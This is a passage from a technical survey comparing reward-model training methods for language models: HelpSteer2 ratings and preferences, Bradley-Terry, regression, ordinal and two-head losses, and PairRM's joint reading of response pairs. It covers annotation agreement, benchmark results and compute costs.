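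They also argue that ratings take less work to collect, since the work grows in proportion to the number of responses rather than the number of pairs. This overstates the difference, because labelers can rank nine responses without judging every pair separately, as they did for InstructGPT. For HelpSteer2, the researchers went back to showing annotators two responses to the same prompt, one after the other, because this produced better-calibrated ratings. This suggests that even an absolute scale is easier to use when annotators can compare responses.

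### Disagreement and ties

Annotators don't all use a five-point scale in the same way. The HelpSteer2 researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's κ, which is

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

where each disagreement counts by the square of its size. Ratings of 0 and 4 therefore count sixteen times as much as ratings of 3 and 4. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

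| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotations | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Improvements to the annotation process included clearer rules for edge cases, such as whether coherence depends on earlier turns of the conversation. The vendor also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. When annotators differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, two more rated the response, and the researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other. They then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

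The final κ of 0.791 therefore partly results from the filtering, and a new annotator would probably agree less well with the published ratings. Agreement on coherence may be low simply because responses average 3.64 out of 4 on this scale, which leaves little variation for annotators to agree about.

Even with careful annotation, the rating scale is still coarse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the same pairs of responses, which annotators made after rating each response. The strength of preference closely followed the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. But the two responses had equal helpfulness ratings in about 27% of pairs, and in 45.5% of these ties the annotators still consistently preferred one response. So in about one pair in eight, people noticed a difference that the helpfulness ratings don't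 show. The other four attributes may record some of these differences, but a model that predicts helpfulness alone isn't trained to score the two responses differently.

### Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and the results of 2023 and 2024

The first HelpSteer dataset served mainly to train policies. Wang and colleagues used SteerLM to fine-tune Llama 2 70B on HelpSteer and an older dataset, Open Assistant. The resulting model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of two-turn questions graded by GPT-4. In November 2023 this was the highest score for an open model that had not been trained on a stronger model's outputs. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 6.86.

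HelpSteer2 produced a leading reward model. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, trained from NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter language model, reached 92.0% on RewardBench without the older preference sets, which put it first on the leaderboard on June 12, 2024. Training took 256 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors or the equivalent. The researchers also trained Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer2 and on three earlier datasets:

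| Starting model | Training data | RewardBench overall | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | HelpSteer2 | 92.0% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open Assistant | 79.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer | 66.1% | 59.7% |

The researchers credit part of the success to the regression method, since five ratings contain more information than one binary preference and a separate verbosity output helps the model distinguish length from quality. The table gives more support to data quality as the explanation. The first HelpSteer dataset has the same five scales and more responses, yet it produced the weakest model. HelpSteer2 had several annotators per response, stricter filtering, more varied prompts and responses from stronger models. The experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

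The five ratings also overlap. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, and a newer Llama model that Wang and colleagues later trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher on RewardBench than one trained on all five attributes (93.0% against 92.4%). The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the first dataset, so the ratings may do much to reduce a bias towards length.

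Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did not lead for long. By October 1, 2024, a reward model with 27 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had reached 93.8%.

Training policies with the 70-billion-parameter reward model gave mixed results. On MT Bench, this time with a stricter grader, PPO raised the score of a fine-tuned Llama 3 70B from 7.96 to 8.13. But it lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.60 to 0.56. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. A revised version of SteerLM produced the best MT Bench score, 8.28.

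### From one number to a distribution

The revised SteerLM needed the probability of every rating level, which a regression head doesn't provide, so the researchers turned each predicted rating into a bell-like curve. They scaled the rating to a number r between 0 and 1 and used a Beta distribution, from a standard family of curves on that interval, with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). A predicted rating of 3 gives r = 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.35 rating points. Every response with a predicted rating of 3 gets this same curve, so the method can't distinguish a response that annotators agree on from one where they are split between 1 and 4.

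*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which learns the distribution itself. OPRM uses the language model's ordinary output layer and adds no new head. Its prompt gives the scoring criteria and the response, describes 1 to 3 as bad, 4 to 6 as normal and 7 to 9 as good, and ends with "Score:". The output layer then gives a probability for every possible next token. OPRM keeps the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 and rescales them to sum to one. The reward is the average of the digits weighted by these probabilities. Taking the most probable digit instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties. The scale stops at 9 because larger numbers usually take more than one token, so scoring a response would need more than one pass.

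Despite its rating scale, OPRM learns from comparisons. It treats the two scores as independent random draws and maximises the probability that the chosen response draws the higher one:

P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ_s p_chosen(s) · P(rejected scores below s)

Suppose there are only three levels and, from lowest to highest, the chosen response has probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the rejected one 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen response wins with probability 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.63, so the loss is −log 0.63 ≈ 0.46. The rejected response wins with probability 0.11, and the remaining 0.26 is the probability of a tie. The two win probabilities sum to 0.74, so OPRM satisfies antisymmetry only if it accounts for ties, such as by giving half of their probability to each response. The loss counts ties as failures, which pushes the two distributions apart.

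The loss still depends only on the order of the levels. If neither response has any probability at level 9, moving both distributions up by one level leaves the loss unchanged, much like adding a constant to Bradley-Terry scores. Only the descriptions in the template and the model's existing knowledge of numbers tie a 7 to good quality. Region Flooding Tuning therefore adds labels of good, normal or bad to some or all of the responses. In its simplest form, a pair labelled good and bad counts as correct only if the chosen response scores 7 to 9 and the rejected one 1 to 3. This rule rewards a chosen response's 9 no more than a 7, so the final version widens the set of accepted outcomes into a triangle in which a larger gap between the two scores is again rewarded.

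The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on about 130,000 samples and tested them on RewardBench and three newer test sets. PPE Preference contains human choices, PPE Correctness contains problems with verifiable answers, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRM, 32B | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 |
| OPRM with quality labels, 32B | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 |
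| DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model, 27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 |

OPRM has the best average of the four models, largely because of its RMB score, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts human choices better. The models differ in training data and starting network, so an ablation is more informative. Replacing OPRM's loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered results by 1.1 to 2.1%, so OPRM's loss gives a modest advantage while the model still processes each response only once.

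The quality labels improved calibration more than ranking. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 10.6% to 5.2% when the researchers tested the bad, normal and good tiers on RewardBench. Some of this improvement may reflect agreement with GPT-4o, which supplied most of the training labels and helped to verify the test labels. A role-playing experiment avoided that problem by using labels from human experts. Quality labels raised OPRM's overall score in that experiment from 68.1 to 70.2, compared with 67.9 for a Bradley-Terry model that used the same labels to give clearer preferences more weight.

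The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this approach, in which a score can be any real number. In this case, each response's score is a fixed quality r plus independent Gumbel noise with scale 1. The difference between two scores then follows a logistic distribution with mean r_chosen − r_rejected and scale 1, so the probability that the chosen response scores higher is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Bradley-Terry therefore assumes that the score distributions of all responses have the same shape and spread and differ only in location. OPRM drops this assumption, but its scores are bounded and can tie.

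Dropping it also makes intransitive preferences possible. Suppose response A scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But all three distributions average 5, so the cycle disappears when OPRM reduces each one to a single reward.

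## HelpSteer2-Preference and the direct test of ratings against comparisons

Leaderboards can't show whether ratings or comparisons produce better reward models. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was trained on ratings and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on comparisons, but they also differ in size, base model, prompts, responses and annotators. Before October 2024, no public dataset had both good ratings and good comparisons for the same responses.

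Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by subtracting one response's rating from another's. Wang and colleagues tried this in early experiments and found that Bradley-Terry models trained on the converted labels did comparatively poorly. They attribute this to cases where people prefer one of two responses with equal ratings. Noise is another obstacle, because models trained on very noisy labels stay close to chance on hard pairs whichever method they use. Regression models trained on HelpSteer2 had already proved strong, so the team released comparisons of the same responses as HelpSteer2-Preference and trained both regression and Bradley-Terry models.

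### Collecting both labels

After rating the two responses to a prompt, annotators chose one of six labels, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so they had to prefer one response unless they judged both invalid. Their instructions were to prefer the shorter response if the two seemed otherwise equal.

Three to five annotators labelled most pairs. Wang and colleagues applied the same filter as for the ratings, removing the 10% of pairs whose three closest labels spanned more than 2 points. For example, they removed a pair labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3 because the closest three labels, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points. They also excluded as ties another 22% of pairs, whose average label rounded to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Agreement between annotators rose from a κ of 0.489 to 0.878,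 largely because of this filtering.

The comparisons favored one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. In 7.4% of the samples, the comparisons averaged out to a tie even though the helpfulness ratings differed by at least a point.

Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour the response they read last. A model that reads both responses together could learn a position bias from this imbalance.

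### Using the strength of a preference

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Wang and colleagues tested two losses that use the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

Margin: L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Scaled: L = −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The margin loss, which Meta had used for Llama 2, asks for a larger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss is new and counts a strong preference as if it occurred m times in the data. For a pair with m = 3, the losses are:

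| Chosen score minus rejected score | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

Training depends on the slopes of these losses. When the model scores the chosen response 3 points higher, the slope has size 0.50 for the margin loss and 0.14 for the scaled loss. When the model scores it 3 points lower, the sizes are 1.00 and 2.86. The scaled loss therefore concentrates training on clear preferences that the model gets wrong. The margin loss also ties the annotators' labels to the units of the score. A gap of 3 corresponds to a win probability of 95%, but annotators may not mean this by "much better".

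### Results at 70 billion parameters

All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. These are their accuracies on RewardBench:

| Training | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
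| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Both responses read together, label only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

The best regression model trained from scratch beat the best Bradley-Terry model by 0.3 points. Given the number of pairs in each category, a score of this size has a sampling error of about half a point, so the test does not show that either method is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of preference.

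For each run, HelpSteer2-Preference also tested up to four checkpoints on RewardBench and reported the best score. This probably raises every score slightly and makes small differences less reliable.

The amount of training also differed. Regression can learn from tied pairs, and the regression models went through their data twice, while the Bradley-Terry models overfit on a second pass. The regression models therefore processed about three times as many responses. Training them took 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors or the equivalent, compared with 8 hours for the Bradley-Terry models.

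The pairwise model in the last row reads both responses in one prompt and names the better one. A version that first wrote out a justification scored only 88.1. Wang and colleagues suspect that the task is harder because the model must judge each response and then compare the judgements. The plain Bradley-Terry model is the fairest comparison, since it also ignores the strength of preference. The pairwise model nearly matches it on Chat Hard and beats it on Safety, so its lower overall score comes mostly from Reasoning. The pairwise model also learned by predicting text, without a scalar head, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reading the responses together. The researchers caution that a larger or more varied dataset could change the result.

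### Ratings first, then comparisons

The best models used both kinds of label. Wang and colleagues continued training the helpfulness regression model on comparisons with the scaled loss, which raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7. The plain and margin losses did not improve on the regression model.

The gain seems to come from the new labels. When the researchers repeated the second stage with comparisons derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings, the score was 92.9. Reversing the order of the stages gave 92.2, which is worse than regression alone. They think this is because Bradley-Terry scores range from about −35 to 5, so a regression model initialized from a Bradley-Terry model makes very large errors on ratings between 0 and 4.

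The last step used ExPO, which extends the change in weights between two models, here the regression model and the Bradley-Terry model trained from it. ExPO raised the score by 0.4 points to 94.1, but this gain is within the sampling error and followed a search over 29 settings.

Comparison training also removes the fixed rating scale. The final model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the rejected one as the chosen one, so a threshold such as "at least 3 for helpfulness" no longer works. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering data and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning.

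The model led the RewardBench leaderboard of more than 140 reward models on October 1, 2024, scoring 94.1 to Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's 93.8. The researchers later learned that 42 of their prompts partly overlapped with RewardBench. Removing these lowered the score of the version without extrapolation from 93.7 to 93.3. Skywork's model was well ahead on Chat Hard, with 91.4 against 85.7. The gap was at most 2.2 points on the parts that people had labelled, but 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had supplied the labels. Skywork's training data included GPT-4 judgements, which may explain much of its lead on Chat Hard.

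### Policies trained with the new model

Wang and colleagues used the reward model that scored 94.1 to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a policy. They tested the trained policy on MT Bench, AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length, and Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Versions of GPT-4 judged the responses on all three benchmarks.

| Policy | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
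|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| PPO with the 70B HelpSteer2 regression model | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 |
| PPO with the new reward model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE with the new reward model | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

REINFORCE here means the leave-one-out method, RLOO, with four responses per prompt. Its Arena Hard score of 85.0 was the highest the researchers knew of at the time. Switching from PPO to REINFORCE helped far more than switching reward models, so the score reflects the algorithm as much as the reward model. The older reward model also started from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, and the researchers did not train a policy with their new regression model. The table therefore can't show which kind of label gives the better training signal.

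Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, provided a more direct test of the labels. The policy scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 52.8 on Arena Hard when trained on the collected comparisons, compared with 32.6 and 47.7 when trained on comparisons derived from ratings. Asking annotators to compare responses was therefore worth the effort for DPO. The test is weaker evidence about regression, which uses the ratings directly.

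### Forty smaller models

Results from Ahrabian and colleagues allow the same comparison at smaller sizes, across 40 starting models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained their Bradley-Terry models on HelpSteer2-Preference with the plain loss and searched for the best learning rate in each case. Regression scored higher for 37 of the 40 starting models, and its average lead over all 40 was about 13 points.

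| Starting model | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 85.9 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Phi-3-small-8k-instruct | 72.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 59.0 | 61.6 |

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the starting model gets stronger, which would fit the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Their own scores offer little support for this. The gap for gemma-2-9b-it, which produced the best regression model, is 15.8 points, which is above average. The largest gap, 28.2 points, is for Falcon3-10B, the biggest model they trained.

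Two features of the experiment favour regression. First, the comparison data excludes tied pairs, while the ratings include them. With one pass over the comparisons, two over the ratings and batches of 64, a Bradley-Terry model received about 106 training steps and a regression model more than 600. Second, Ahrabian and colleagues combined the five regression outputs using the weights that gave the best accuracy on the validation comparisons, so the regression models also benefited from preference labels. This advantage is probably small, because there are only 352 validation pairs and they were also used to choose checkpoints for the Bradley-Terry models. Ahrabian and colleagues did not train a regression model on helpfulness alone, which would have needed no weights.

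Neither feature seems large enough to explain 13 points, since NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry models did well with the same filtered pairs. Some of the small Bradley-Terry models appear to have barely learned the task. Falcon3-10B reached only 53.1% on Chat, the easiest category, while its regression counterpart reached 95.5%. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training. Their result is good evidence that regression is easier to get working with a small model and a few thousand prompts. It is weaker evidence about which method is better when both work well.

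Training on more comparisons seems to help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with the Bradley-Terry loss on another dataset. The model scored 68.5 with 40,000 pairs and 76.3 with 400,000. Ahrabian and colleagues started from the same model and got 57.8 with fewer than 7,000 pairs. Their regression version scored 77.6.

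To separate the effect of the loss from that of the training settings, researchers can train each kind of model with the settings chosen for the other. *Poolwise* (2026) includes such runs, along with regression on ratings reduced to two values. But its models have only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether the near-tie at 70 billion remains when the settings are swapped.

### Two heads on one transformer

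Training on ratings and then on comparisons improved accuracy but lost the rating scale. Zhang and colleagues instead train on both at once, with two heads on the same transformer. One head gives a single score and learns from comparisons, while the other predicts the attribute ratings. The combined loss, averaged over the examples in each dataset, is

L = −log σ(w · (h_chosen − h_rejected)) + Σ (â_k − a_k)²

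where h is the last token's hidden state, w the weights of the first head, and â_k and a_k the predicted and actual ratings. The two terms can use different prompts and responses. A single pass through the transformer supplies both outputs, so the second head adds almost no cost.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two losses support each other because accurate scores lead to accurate preferences. Suppose that each response has a true score g, and that the probability of A beating B is P* = σ(g_A − g_B). The model predicts P = σ(r_A − r_B). Since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4,

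|P − P*| ≤ ¼ · |(r_A − r_B) − (g_A − g_B)|

If the scores have a root-mean-square error of e, and the errors for A and B are independent and average zero, the difference between the scores has a root-mean-square error of √2 · e. The average error in the probability is then at most √2 · e/4, or 0.14 when e is 0.4. The published lemma states this bound without requiring independence. But if the model always overrates one response and underrates the other by the same amount, the difference is off by 2e and the bound rises to e/2, or 0.2 for the same e. The general argument still holds with this larger constant.

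A model can rank responses well without scoring them accurately, since its scores could all be off by the same constant. A small scoring error can reverse the ranking of two responses that are almost equally good. Inferring good ranking from accurate scores also assumes that ratings and preferences come from the same true score. HelpSteer2 contains many consistent preferences between equally rated responses, which calls this assumption into question.

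A second theorem concerns the shared transformer. If the two kinds of label are positively correlated, each provides information about the weights that both heads use, so joint training should make both heads more accurate, given enough data. The same reasoning would apply to almost any related task, so it doesn't show that ratings and comparisons combine especially well.

In the experiments, joint training improved both heads. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the comparison head scored 77.8 on RewardBench, against 68.5 for a model trained on the comparisons alone. The best competing method, which adds a text-generation objective to the reward model, reached 76.4. The rating head improved even more, from 66.0 to 79.9. These gains look smaller beside the results of Ahrabian and colleagues, who trained ordinary regression models on HelpSteer2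 from the same starting models:

| Starting model | Regression, Zhang and colleagues | Rating head after joint training | Regression, Ahrabian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.3 | 56.8 | 77.7 |

For the first two models, joint training beats the stronger regression baseline by only 0.8 and 2.3 points, despite using 40,000 additional comparisons. The Llama run used no additional data, because Zhang and colleagues derived its comparisons from the HelpSteer2 ratings. Joint training improved the Llama model too, but its result is about 21 points below what Ahrabian and colleagues got from regression alone. The attribute weights may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues take a plain average of the joint model's attribute outputs. If they did the same for the baseline,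 both models reward a response for being long and complex.

The rating head did well with better weights. Zhang and colleagues trained a small extra network to choose the weights for each prompt. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, compared with 88.8 for NVIDIA's Llama 3 70B model trained on HelpSteer2. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on HelpSteer2 and Skywork's comparisons reached 90.4.

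They also tested whether joint training reduces over-optimisation. They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO and judged its responses with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. With a plain Bradley-Terry model as the reward, the judge's scores rose slowly and then fell, while the Bradley-Terry model's own scores kept rising. With the jointly trained comparison head, the judge's scores rose throughout. In a further test on 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the joint model 75.7% of the time and the policy trained with the plain model 23.8% of the time. The plain model had learned from comparisons alone, so some of this advantage may come from the extra human ratings rather than from the two heads sharing a transformer.

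## PairRM and the joint reading of two responses

NVIDIA's pairwise model was a language model that named the better response in text. PairRM is a network designed for comparison, in which an encoder reads the prompt and both responses together and a small classifier scores the two responses. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) introduced the design as PairRanker in *LLM-Blender* and later released a version for general use, PairRM.

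"LLM-Blender" presents a method for combining the strengths of 11 open language models. Vicuna gave the best answer more often than any other model, but only for 21% of prompts, so choosing an answer for each prompt separately could beat relying on one model. PairRanker makes this choice, and a second network, GenFuser, can then merge the three top-ranked answers into a new one.

### Marker tokens and the classifier

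PairRanker starts from DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with about 0.4 billion parameters. An encoder is a transformer that represents text rather than generates it. DeBERTa's attention is bidirectional, so every position can attend to every other. The input is a single sequence containing the prompt, the first response and the second response, each preceded by its own marker token.

The classifier uses the last layer's hidden states at the three markers, written here as h_x, h_1 and h_2. It joins the prompt's state to each response's state and passes both combinations through the same five-layer network g:

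s_1 = g([h_x ; h_1])

s_2 = g([h_x ; h_2])

The margin s_1 − s_2 is positive when the model rates the first response higher. Under causal attention, the state at the first response's marker could not depend on either response, because both come after it. Bidirectional attention lets the state depend on both, so s_1 scores the first response relative to the second and can change if the second response is replaced.

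Jiang and colleagues train the network with binary cross-entropy:

L = −log σ(s_winner) − log(1 − σ(s_loser))

If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser −0.4, the two terms of the loss are 0.26 and 0.51. The formula printed in the paper appears to omit the second term by mistake, since the appendix describes the loss as binary cross-entropy, and the model could minimise the first term alone by giving every response a high score.

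This loss applies the sigmoid to each score separately, whereas Bradley-Terry applies it to the difference between the scores. If the first response wins 70% of comparisons like this one, the loss is lowest at scores of about 0.85 and −0.85, since σ(0.85) ≈ 0.7 and σ(−0.85) ≈ 0.3. The margin is then about 1.69. Anyone who treats it as a Bradley-Terry score difference will get σ(1.69) ≈ 0.84 and overestimate the model's confidence, but applying the sigmoid to half the margin gives the correct 0.7.

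### What attention between the responses adds

Suppose two long solutions to a maths problem are identical except that one contains 7 × 8 = 56 and the other 7 × 8 = 54. A scalar model reads each solution separately, so it can't use the first to locate the error in the second. When a model reads both together, the matching text around the two products makes it easy for attention at "54" to find "56" in the other solution. The hidden state at "54" can then encode the disagreement, and later layers can focus on that step, although the model still has to determine which product is right.

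Joint reading also lets the margin be any function of the prompt and both responses, not only a difference between two separate scores. The model can therefore represent general preferences, including cycles. However, this flexibility explains little of PairRanker's success, because its training labels came from an automatic score for each response, and such labels can't form a cycle.

Some evidence for the first advantage comes from experiments in which rankers chose among many outputs of one model. The comparison is with SummaReranker, which reads the prompt and one response together and scores that response. All three metrics measure overlap with a reference text.

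| Task and metric | Average reference length | Model's default output | SummaReranker's choice | PairRanker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, ROUGE-1 | 70 words | 44.56 | 47.16 | 47.39 |
| Chinese-English translation, BLEU | 31 words | 19.29 | 19.40 | 20.47 |
| Sentences from given concepts, CIDEr | 13 words | 15.48 | 15.29 | 15.86 |

PairRanker's lead over SummaReranker is about 0.5% on the summaries, 5.5% on the translations and 3.7% on the sentences. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shorter outputs are more alike and so harder to tell apart when scored separately. The pattern fits this explanation, but three tasks with different metrics aren't enough to establish it.

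A prompted language model can also gain from joint reading simply because its separate scores often tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared the responses in 7,000 pairs and also scored each response separately from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, so many pairs tied, and direct comparison recovered many of the lost distinctions. Direct comparison was 94.1% accurate when the true difference in quality was large, but still only 66.3% accurate when it was small. A scalar head outputs an unrounded number and rarely produces ties, so it gains less from joint reading in this way.

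### Training data and ranking results

Jiang and colleagues built the MixInstruct dataset by collecting responses from all 11 models to 110,000 prompts, 100,000 of them for training. The training labels came from BARTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a response matches a reference answer. Each prompt's 11 responses form 55 pairs, but training on five pairs per prompt was enough for decent results. Some pairs included the reference answer. Training took two days on one graphics processor.

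For 5,000 test prompts, ChatGPT compared all 55 pairs with the reference answer in view, and the number of wins determined each response's rank.

| Method of choosing a response | Average rank (lower is better) | Choice in ChatGPT's top three | Correlation with ChatGPT's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.14 | 29.1% | 0.00 |
| Always Open Assistant, the best single model | 3.90 | 52.0% | – |
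| Highest BARTScore | 3.69 | 57.3% | 0.38 |
| SummaReranker | 3.66 | 57.5% | 0.41 |
| SimCLS | 3.50 | 60.7% | 0.40 |
| PairRanker | 3.20 | 65.1% | 0.47 |

PairRanker did better than BARTScore, the source of its labels, although BARTScore uses the reference answer and PairRanker does not. Errors in the labels may partly average out over many prompts. Beating BARTScore doesn't require joint reading, since SimCLS also did it, and SimCLS encodes the prompt and the response separately and uses the similarity of the two vectors as the score. Using GenFuser to merge PairRanker's top three responses improved the average rank to 3.01.

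Joint reading may not account for all of PairRanker's clear lead over SummaReranker and SimCLS. Their output layers and training losses also differ from PairRanker's, and Jiang and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical network that reads one response at a time.

For the classifier, joining the prompt's hidden state to each response's worked better than averaging the hidden states or leaving out the prompt's marker. Squared-error and ranking losses were also tried, but binary cross-entropy was good enough. The rankers also worked on GPT-3, a model they had not been trained for. When choosing among sentences GPT-3 had written from given concepts, PairRanker raised the CIDEr score from 11.12 to 14.07, and SummaReranker raised it to 13.21.

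The released PairRM starts from the same network but was trained on six preference datasets, including Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries. The LLM-Blender project's model card compares how often PairRM, GPT-4 and UltraRM, a scalar reward model with 13 billion parameters, agree with the labels in three test sets.

| Model | Auto-J | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
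| PairRM, 0.4B | 59.05 | 84.62 | 59.00 |
| UltraRM, 13B | 59.85 | 83.71 | 56.00 |
| GPT-4 | 61.90 | 88.69 | 63.87 |

PairRM roughly matches a model more than thirty times its size. The two had different training data, so the table shows what a small joint model can achieve but doesn't isolate the gain from comparing responses directly. On the same model card, ChatGPT's agreement with the Auto-J labels is only 42.7%. This is a reason for caution about the MixInstruct rankings, which ChatGPT produced, although it had reference answers to help it there.

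### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

A pairwise model's margins still have to become a ranking. The order of the responses can affect the margin, a problem known as position bias, so PairRanker reads each pair both ways. If M(i, j) is the margin in favour of i when i comes first, the combined margin is

D(i, j) = M(i, j) − M(j, i)

Swapping i and j only changes the sign of D, so the combined verdict satisfies antisymmetry even if the network does not. Jiang and colleagues tested three ways of using the margins:

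- **Summing logits:** each response's score is the sum of its combined margins over all the others.
- **Counting wins:** each response's score is the number of readings in which the model favours it.
- **A single pass:** the first response in a random order starts as the current best, and each later response replaces it if the combined margin is in the newcomer's favour.

Counting wins and summing logits can rank responses differently. Suppose A beats B by 0.2 and C by 0.3, while B beats C by 4. If PairRM picks the same winner for each pair in both orders, A has the most wins. But the summed margins are 0.5 for A, 3.8 for B and −4.3 for C, so B comes first. Summing logits gives little weight to near-ties, but it also raises B's total because C did so badly against it.

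The three methods performed about equally well in the experiments. On news summaries, summing logits gave a ROUGE-1 score of 47.39, and the other two methods each gave 47.29. On translations, the BLEU scores were 20.47 for summing, 20.30 for counting wins and 20.36 for the single pass. The single pass had the highest CIDEr score on the concept sentences, at 15.93. These results show only a slight advantage for summing over counting wins, although Jiang and colleagues describe summing as much better. They use summing as the default and recommend the single pass when compute is limited.

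The single pass loses so little because a response that beats all the others will win in any order. Once it becomes the current best, no other response can replace it. The order matters only if no response beats all the others, which requires a cycle or a tie in the verdicts.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Suppose a developer wants to rank 8 responses of 400 tokens each to a prompt of 500 tokens. A scalar model makes 8 passes of 900 tokens each, or 7,200 tokens. A pairwise model compares 28 pairs, which takes 56 passes if it reads each pair in both orders. Each pass covers the prompt and two responses, or 1,300 tokens, so the total is 72,800 tokens, about ten times as many.

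The gap widens as responses are added. With 16 responses, the scalar model processes 14,400 tokens and the pairwise model 312,000, nearly 22 times as many. Token counts understate the difference because attention computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. For 8 responses, the pairwise model does almost 15 times as much attention computation.

A causal scalar model can process the prompt once and reuse its hidden states for all 8 responses, which reduces the total further, to 3,700 tokens. PairRM can't do this because its attention is bidirectional, so the prompt's hidden states depend on the responses that follow it. A pairwise model with causal attention could reuse the prompt and the first response of each pair, for a total of 26,100 tokens.

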